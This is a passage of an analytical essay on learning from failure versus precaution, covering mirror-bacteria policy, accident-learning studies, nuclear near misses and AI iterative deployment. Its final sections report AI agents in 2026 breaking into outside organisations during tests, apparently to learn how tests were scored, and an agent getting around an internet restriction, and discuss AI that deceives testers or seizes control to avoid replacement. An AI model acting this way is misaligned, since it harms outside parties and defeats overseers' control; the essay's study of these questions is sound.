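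Deliberate misuse, which Asilomar left out, is central to the new argument. Adamala and colleagues think that once a mirror bacterium with built-in safeguards existed, someone could remove them fairly easily, and others could copy the method. Creating the first one would therefore be dangerous even if no bacterium ever escaped the lab. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but nobody could deliver them to every wild plant and animal.

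Scientists who oppose creating mirror bacteria also see little to gain from them. Recombinant bacteria soon made insulin for people with diabetes, whereas the main use suggested for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids every option is weaker here, because forgoing mirror bacteria gives up little and creates no catastrophic risk of its own.

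Adamala and colleagues recommend that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders not support it, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also bar anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring sales of some ingredients.

### The responses of 2025 and 2026

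Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Ireland reports that a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar produced a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further, recommending a worldwide moratorium. Several American funders have said they will not support such work, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

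In February 2026 the World Health Organization accepted in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. A month later the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before anyone could make mirror life.

These statements provide somewhat less independent confirmation than their number suggests. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes how the scientists who wrote the *Science* paper set up a fund to continue the discussion. The US National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request, and the WHO document closely follows the *Science* paper's argument. The German review probably deserves the most weight, since a standing official committee carried it out.

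The most concrete step came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The policy counts this work as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind. But like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy does not bind institutions that take no federal money, and only encourages them to apply similar oversight. The government has left further controls on private research to a working group.

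Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a society cannot manage mirror life by correcting harms as they appear. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, reports their reasons that there would be few reliable early warnings and that defence might be impossible after the first successful experiment. They want the United States to work openly with China, since secrecy could lead each country to suspect the other of building a weapon.

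### Doubts about the danger and the limits

Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, so the feared harms are extrapolations. Co-hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore acknowledge in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) that some of these harms could not be confirmed without making the organism. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, has warned of public narratives that go beyond the science, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). He prefers a few narrow red lines to a broad framework that tries to foresee every danger.

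Some doubts about the warning concern the biology. Ireland reports that simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but that the evidence on immunity is less certain. Immune systems identify cells partly by the sugar chains on their surfaces, whose handedness varies between species, so our defences may already cope with more variety than the warning assumes. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, British science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues would answer that bacteria the body cannot kill do not need special ways to infect it. The danger therefore depends largely on how well immune systems would respond.

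Researchers can investigate that without building a mirror bacterium, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. *Microbial Primer* suggests another indirect method, measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, since the mismatch is the same in both directions. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that checking the immune response should not be hard for anyone with a laboratory and funding. His centre has listed such questions.

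These experiments serve the same purpose as the polyoma test did for recombinant DNA, but they can show less. NIH could observe recombinant bacteria in mice before lowering each barrier. Biologists studying mirror life would have to stop before making the organism and infer how it would behave. They also have no upper limit on the danger like the one physicists calculated for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A strong immune response to mirror molecules would be a good reason to think the risk is smaller, but it would not show what a living population might do after years of evolution in the wild.

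### Where the line now runs

Nearly everyone in the debate wants research on mirror molecules to continue. These molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them useful as drugs, and WHO does not treat them as a focus of concern. Adamala and colleagues also want most research on building ordinary cells from scratch to continue, though progress there may make mirror life possible sooner. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that mirror life is ten to thirty years away.

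The dispute is about which steps toward a mirror organism to restrict. The American policy bans creating mirror organisms and research with a substantial risk of producing one, but it names no intermediate steps. Adamala and colleagues would also bar making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. Some scientists would bar an even earlier step, making a mirror ribosome, which is a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Others want mirror ribosomes because they would make useful molecules cheaper to produce. Fady opposes making them but told Ireland he could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell.

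That condition would be hard to enforce. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues could reach almost everyone who was able to do the experiments. Ireland reports that the scientists behind the 2024 warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a ban would interrupt no one's work. But no binding international ban exists, and many more laboratories may be able to make the bacteria by the time one is needed.

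## What studies of many accidents and many warnings show

Biologists arguing about mirror bacteria have no accidents to study, so they look to the history of other technologies. A single case can easily mislead them, because every accident has its own causes and people tend to remember the cases that suit their argument. Some researchers have therefore studied hundreds or thousands of accidents together, to see when organisations and governments learn from them. Others have collected old warnings and checked which ones came true.

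### Whether airlines and rocket builders learn from failure

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997 to see whether an airline's record over three years predicted its later rate of accidents and incidents. Airlines with more past events later had somewhat lower rates, after allowing for size, age, profits and the experience of the whole industry.

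They also sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied they were with the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The average rate was about 4 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of an airline's causes went with about 1.7 fewer.

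Haunschild and Sullivan think that when accidents have varied causes, managers look beyond the pilot for explanations. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying to leave on time. The airlines that benefited from varied causes were mainly those with few types of aircraft.

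Airlines did not seem to learn more from worse accidents. Those whose past accidents had been more severe later had higher accident rates, perhaps because they had deeper problems to begin with.

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined space launches, where failure is common and hard to hide. Of the more than 4,600 launches it covered between 1957 and 2004, 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had suffered failures became less likely to fail again, but the study found little sign that they learned from success. It estimated that after a year an organisation still had 89 percent of what it had learned from a failure and 34 percent of what it had learned from a success.

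*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual method in this field, which predicts each outcome from the number of successes and failures so far. Suppose a rocket fails at random one time in a hundred and its builders never learn anything. Between failures, the count of successes rises while the count of failures stays the same, and each run of successes ends in a failure. The method therefore makes past successes appear to raise the risk of failure and past failures appear to lower it. When applied to random data, it produced false evidence of learning far more often than the one time in twenty that the usual test should allow.

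The article's next analysis avoided the problem by using only recent outcomes in about 112,000 American liver transplants. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die.

This weakens the study on launches, which relied on running totals of successes and failures, but it does not refute the earlier studies. The airline study is less affected because it counted only the previous three years, which is close to the remedy the article recommends, and because it used a different measure for its finding about varied causes.

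### Why people take a lucky escape for proof of safety

Near misses could teach the same lessons as accidents without the deaths, and there are many more of them. Flight crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined the records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses that were obviously dangerous, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses that looked harmless, such as a faulty cockpit display or a plane that kept rolling when it should have stopped.

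Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from near misses of a kind already known to have caused accidents. This supports the worry that airline analysts will miss the first signs of a new kind of failure.

*Near-miss bias* is the tendency to treat an escape from harm as evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that ended well only by chance. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

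A run of near misses is often weak evidence that something is safe. Suppose a gas leak explodes only if there is a spark nearby, which happens one time in ten. A crew then has a 35 percent chance of seeing ten leaks in a row end harmlessly, and could easily conclude that leaks are not dangerous.

How people describe a near miss affects how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions afterwards, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more. Many real events can be described either way. Lodge recounts in *The Public Management of Risk* that in July 2007 floodwater in England came within two centimetres of a critical electricity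 substation, whose loss would have meant evacuating up to 1.5 million people. Officials could have said that the site had survived a severe flood, or that slightly more rain would have flooded it.

Organisations also depend on their staff to notice near misses and report them. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only a third correctly recognised a near miss, and half rarely or never reported one. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. In that study, people were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, so a fall in reports can be a sign that safety is getting less attention.

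### How organisations forget

NASA lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Francisco Polidoro, David Chandler and Pamela Haunschild studied the two disasters to find out why organisations repeat large mistakes, according to The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016). A seal leaked on *Challenger* and a piece of insulating foam broke *Columbia*'s wing, but both times managers had seen similar damage on earlier flights and had come to accept it.

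The year before the *Columbia* disaster, foam broke off *Atlantis* and damaged one of its booster rockets. NASA hardly investigated, because the mission had succeeded, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After *Columbia*, investigators recommended 29 changes. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram attributes the *Columbia* disaster, the second of the shuttle program, to gradual forgetting as managers went back to focusing on launch schedules and costs.

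If NASA forgot at the rate that Madsen and Desai estimated, it had kept only about 14 percent of the lessons of *Challenger* by 2003. Given the doubts about their method, this figure only illustrates how a modest yearly loss adds up when disasters are far apart. As an organisation becomes safer, these gaps grow, and it has to remember the lessons for longer without a new disaster to remind it.

### Near accidents with nuclear weapons

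In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to test two theories. According to Perrow's theory, complex and tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents. High reliability theory, whose supporters Sagan said included Wildavsky, Morone and Woodhouse, held that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they train people well, build in backups and learn from their mistakes. Sagan had expected high reliability theory to do better, since there had never been an accidental nuclear war.

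He found one dangerous incident after another. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms across the region. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin had faulty wiring, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

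Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979, a simulated attack again appeared to be real, this time on the screens of the command responsible for warning of a Soviet strike.

Sagan concluded that the military had learned much less from such events than high reliability theory predicted. People in the field had reasons to conceal mistakes, commanders preferred to blame individuals rather than the system, and secrecy kept units from hearing about each other's errors. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that he listed several alert practices that continued even after the Cuban crisis had shown they were dangerous.

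The absence of an accidental war is weak evidence that the system is safe, just as ten harmless gas leaks would be. A defender of the military could still argue that the backups worked every time. Sagan looked for failures, so his book does not show how many faults people routinely caught and corrected.

### When governments change the rules after a disaster

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied American policy after terrorist attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes. A government can pass a law without learning anything, so he looked for signs that officials had discussed a disaster's causes and changed policy to match. Large disasters got attention, but whether anyone learned from them depended a good deal on whether someone had ideas ready. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for stronger buildings. For a long time no comparable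 group did the same with hurricanes, and Congress concentrated on relief. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress adopted aviation security measures that experts had been recommending since the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. In Carpenter's account of the FDA, officials had likewise drafted reforms before the crisis that got them passed.

In a 2009 article, Birkland warned that officials often write "lessons learned" reports mainly to show that they have done something. Counting reports, or even new laws, can therefore exaggerate how much a government has learned.

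*The Paradox of Organizing* (2011) argues that visible disasters helped environmental campaigners overcome most people's reluctance to work for a benefit that everyone shares. Its examples include the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the oil spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. Lodge adds that a vivid name such as "mad cow" can make a risk visible even without scenes of destruction.

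Rules made after a crisis may still be bad ones. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It found no standard reaction. Governments passed sweeping laws after some crises, reorganised an agency after others, and changed little after the rest. This is evidence against both the common claim that governments always overreact and the hope that a crisis will reliably bring reform.

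One danger is that a new rule addresses only the kind of disaster that just happened. After the 1989 oil spill in Alaska, Congress required oil tankers to have double hulls, which did nothing to prevent the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. Balleisen and his colleagues saw advantages in permanent investigators such as the NTSB. A one-off commission may have more prestige and a wider remit, but it dissolves after it reports. A permanent board keeps its experts and can check whether anyone has followed its advice. The collision over the Potomac shows that a permanent board is not enough if the regulator can ignore its advice.

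### Asbestos, leaded petrol and other late lessons

Slow harms seldom produce a disaster for anyone to investigate, so people usually first hear of them through warnings. The EU's European Environment Agency collected histories of such warnings in the two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). The first contained 14 cases, from overfishing to mad cow disease, and the second added about twenty more. In most cases, the authorities acted years or decades after a warning had given them good reason to.

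In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. From 1931 Britain required some factories to control the dust, but it did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the first volume, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 19 billion euros.

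Leaded petrol is a harder case for people who hope to learn from small harms, because its history began with a very visible harm. Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, found in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 the concentrated compound poisoned workers at a refinery in New Jersey, and five of them died. The makers suspended sales while a government committee spent a few months examining 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good reason for a ban but asked for longer studies, which the government never paid for.

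The industry learned to handle the liquid more safely, but the larger danger was lead in exhaust, which slowly harmed children's brains. A study of adult men lasting only a few months could hardly have revealed this harm. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

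These histories are good evidence of why governments delay, but not of how often warnings are right, because the editors chose warnings that had come true. Fourteen correct warnings would be impressive out of twenty, but not out of two thousand.

### How many alarms were false

In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner used a literature search and interviews with experts to find cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. Of 88 such alleged false alarms, they agreed with the critics on only four: a feared epidemic of corn blight, the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and the risk to consumers from irradiated food.

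They rejected some of the others because the risks were real, and some because the government had never regulated at all. In other cases, the scientific question was still open or the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

The count is a fair answer to critics who had offered those cases as proof that precaution usually misfires. But it does not mean that only 4 or 5 percent of all alarms are false, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of warnings. Hansen and Tickner also did not count an alarm as false while scientists were still unsure, and they made the judgements themselves in a volume that argued for more precaution. A critic could go through the same list and judge many more of the alarms false. False alarms are also hard to confirm, because once a product is off the market, few people will pay to prove that it was safe.

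The harm each kind of error does matters as much as how often it occurs. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and roughly one in 100,000 of them developed a paralysing illness as a result. That harm was serious, but a real epidemic could have killed far more people. If ignoring a true warning does ten times as much harm as obeying a false one, regulators should act on any warning with a better than one in eleven chance of being right.

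### Whether Europe is more precautionary than America

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and others, tested the common view that Europe relies on precaution and the United States on trial and error. If that view were correct, researchers could compare the two to see which approach works better.

Besides detailed case studies, the book reports a quantitative study led by James Hammitt. His team listed nearly 3,000 risks from the literature, drew 100 at random, and judged whether European or American rules on each risk were stricter in each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. European rules became slightly stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, but for most risks the relative strictness did not change much.

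The famous disputes had given a misleading impression. Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and about blood donors who might carry mad cow disease. Random sampling avoids choosing cases to suit an argument, but it gives a trivial risk the same weight as a major one, and rules that are strict on paper may be weakly enforced. Still, American and European rules were on average about equally strict, which makes it harder to credit America's faster growth to trial and error or Europe's longer lives to precaution.

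### Harms that have never happened

All of these studies need events to count. Haunschild and Sullivan had 2,710 yearly airline records, but they could not measure the variety of causes in 929 of them because the airline had no accidents or incidents in the previous three years. They could estimate the effect of this gap because they had plenty of records from other airlines. Researchers have no such records for a kind of disaster that has never happened anywhere.

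Findings about how people behave probably carry over to other technologies better than findings about rates. Staff at a laboratory or a missile base are as likely as airline managers to feel reassured by a lucky escape, or to keep quiet about a mistake. But nobody can tell from rocket launches how many small failures people would have to learn from to prevent a new kind of disaster, or whether any small failures would come first. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines did not learn from near misses of a kind that had never ended in an accident. Organisations that work with a new kind of danger are in the same position, because all their near misses are of this sort.

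## Artificial intelligence: release and learn, or restrain before a first irreversible failure

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have no record of disasters to compare their small failures with. Many release each new system, see what goes wrong, and use what they learn to make the next one safer. Their strongest critics think this will work only until a system can stop people from correcting it.

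Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that companies train on huge amounts of text and then on practice tasks. An *agent* is a model connected to tools such as a web browser so it can carry out a long task with little supervision. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code written line by line, and developers discover much of it only by running the model.

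### The case for releasing systems and learning from them

*Iterative deployment* means releasing successively stronger AI systems so that developers and society can learn from each. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains why it favours this approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore thought the best preparation was to practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, and says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, which would let it study each one to prepare for the next and give everyone else time to adjust.

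Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. He argues that GPT-2 was already a case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in steps and shared what it had learned at each (Fortune, 2025). In his view, it shows that caution and learning from use can go together, as Morone and Woodhouse found in other industries.

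OpenAI calls findings from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company may test it in a secure setting or offer it only to trusted users. This approach is less permissive than critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI itself decides when a risk has become unacceptable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without expecting AGI soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took nearly forty years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds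 of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its success in the tests came partly from cases doctors already suspected.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which they say includes preparing before any harm occurs. They recommend incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against computer attacks. They oppose most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws. They admit that making AI widely available could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. In response, they say governments should proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

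A third argument starts from the falling cost of training AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and no government could supervise everyone able to afford it. Society therefore also has to reduce the damage AI does once people have it.

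Bernardi and colleagues divide measures for adapting to AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make it harder to find out who works there (avoidance), train its staff to recognise the emails (defence), and keep some misleading documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy). Society as a whole has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the ability to keep doing this, which is close to institutional capacity. They concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may become permanent in the meantime.

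### The case that the first serious failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They divide the problem of *alignment*, making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, into the periods before and after an AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. Developers can see and fix a failure in the first period, but a failure in the second might leave nobody alive to fix it. In the second period, developers therefore have to rely on alignment they achieved earlier, under different conditions.

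They accept that people can run useful tests on weaker systems. But in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, they write that the case that matters "will not be quite the same". For example, developers could trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, and train it not to take it. The developers would then know how an AI behaves when it is weak enough to be fooled and the chance is fake, but they would still have to guess how one would behave if it found a real chance by itself.

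The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this with the loss of Mars Observer, a $813 million American space probe launched in 1992. The probe stopped communicating after eleven months, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought that fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had plenty of experience with rockets, but this fault needed a long flight to develop, and nobody could repair the probe in space.

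Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies understand the failures they do see. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they describe the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when a language model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

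Another MIRI essay, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, disputes the idea that gradual progress is safe, because progress can be smooth and still far too fast for anyone to adjust. It notes that OpenAI expects AI to change the world more than the last five centuries have, and takes this to mean within a few years. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would begin within a few years. The essay's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. It argues that a company that believes its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it will not, which is the Wingspread rule.

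### How much weak systems can teach about strong ones

Defenders of gradual release reply that there may be no single moment after which mistakes become fatal. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest there is such a moment. It also criticizes the book for describing reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but never mentioning the many that worked.

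Narayanan and Kapoor think a dangerous AI would fail in some minor job before anyone gave it an important one. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. One objection is that a capable AI might behave well only during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, and better AI helps them detect deception.

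They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observation then ruled that out. But the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was speculative in the same sense, and physicists did the calculations before the test. If research can show whether a risk is real, that is a reason to do the research first.

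Some people in the discussion of *Irretrievability* hold a middle position. They accept that there will be a first attempt that has to succeed, but think developers can learn a good deal about it from earlier experiments, though how much depends on the details. For example, suppose a superintelligence could go fatally wrong in ten independent ways, and developers find and fix every fault that shows up in weaker systems. If each fault has a one in twenty chance of appearing only in the superintelligence, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one remains. If each has a one in a thousand chance, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 1 percent.

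Nobody knows which of these numbers is closer to the truth. Releasing more weak systems helps developers find the faults those systems have, but not the faults that appear only in stronger ones. To predict those, developers need a theory of how behaviour changes as systems grow stronger. Molina and Rowland had a comparable theory for CFCs, but AI researchers still lack one.

### What a useful warning shot would need

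Many people who fear a catastrophe hope for a *warning shot*, a limited harm that reveals the danger of a much larger one while there is still time to act. An event needs many qualities to serve this purpose. It has to be likely enough to be worth planning for and come early enough. It should also be visceral, so that people feel it, sudden, so that they don't gradually get used to it, and surprising, since an event that everyone expected will change few minds.

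People must then be able to tell that AI caused the harm, and conclude that AI needs restraint. Finally, someone must have a workable response ready. Birkland found this with earthquakes, and the FDA's allies had a response ready in 1962.

Few imaginable disasters meet all these conditions. If a terrorist used AI to create a virus, the deaths would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped; scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. The epidemic would also increase demand for AI in medicine. An attack on essential services might be easier to trace. In 2021 criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, to shut down, and Americans noticed because petrol stations ran dry. But cyberattacks have been getting worse for years, so another might not surprise anybody.

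Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn the wrong lesson from an early AI disaster. They expect any visible disaster to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. After an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, a company might argue that the real danger was terrorists, and that it had to build a stronger AI quickly to defend against them.

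A commenter on *A non-review* suggests that a clearer warning could come from an AI that had only a 10 percent chance of seizing control but tried anyway because it expected its developers to replace it soon. But people would learn little from such a failed attempt about a later AI that was almost certain to succeed.

People also tend to interpret an event as support for what they already wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of September 2001 as an opportunity to do so, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. COVID-19, by contrast, did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. The United States adopted a policy against some of this research in July 2026, more than six years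 after the outbreak.

The same objection applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would probably see almost any AI accident as a reason to halt. One protection is to announce in advance which events should lead to which actions. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that public standards for when to stop training a model would be important. A published standard makes it harder for a company to explain away an event that meets it, or for the company's critics to claim that every event does.

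### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that staff did not want and that their tests had missed. Staff paused access, wrote new tests, improved the monitoring and then restored access. OpenAI concluded that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". For that episode the conclusion is reasonable, because a small group of employees found the problem before the public had the model.

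That same day, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the intrusion, which took place on 11–13 July while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

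On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

These events count against both main arguments for learning from use. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from how people use AI, and much less from its development, but all of these break-ins happened while developers were testing their models. Iterative deployment limits harm by giving a new system to a few people first, which does not help if a test can damage an outside company before any release. The Castle Bravo test also harmed people far outside the test site.

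METR, however, could explain much of what the agents had been doing and why. That is closer to an accident investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares thought possible. But investigators who can read the agents' messages still do not know what in a model's training produced the behaviour, or whether a more capable agent would leave such a readable record.

### What the companies and governments did next

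OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model to selected customers.

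On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot, and the company stopped that training run. By 25 September it had announced a much wider pause on nearly all work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India presented the September incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

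A supporter of iterative deployment could fairly point out that nobody is known to have been hurt, and that OpenAI gave up a valuable release because of what its staff had found. Yet the September agent got past a restriction two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company had strong reason to check its restrictions. OpenAI caught this failure itself, which suggests that it had become better at noticing such events, but it had not yet learned to prevent them.

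Governments responded too, but mostly without creating new legal duties. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel that it and China could use to warn each other about AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what companies build.

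The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the legal power to enforce American consumer protection and competition law. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. However, Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

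The clearest binding rules are state laws passed before the break-ins. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the act. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

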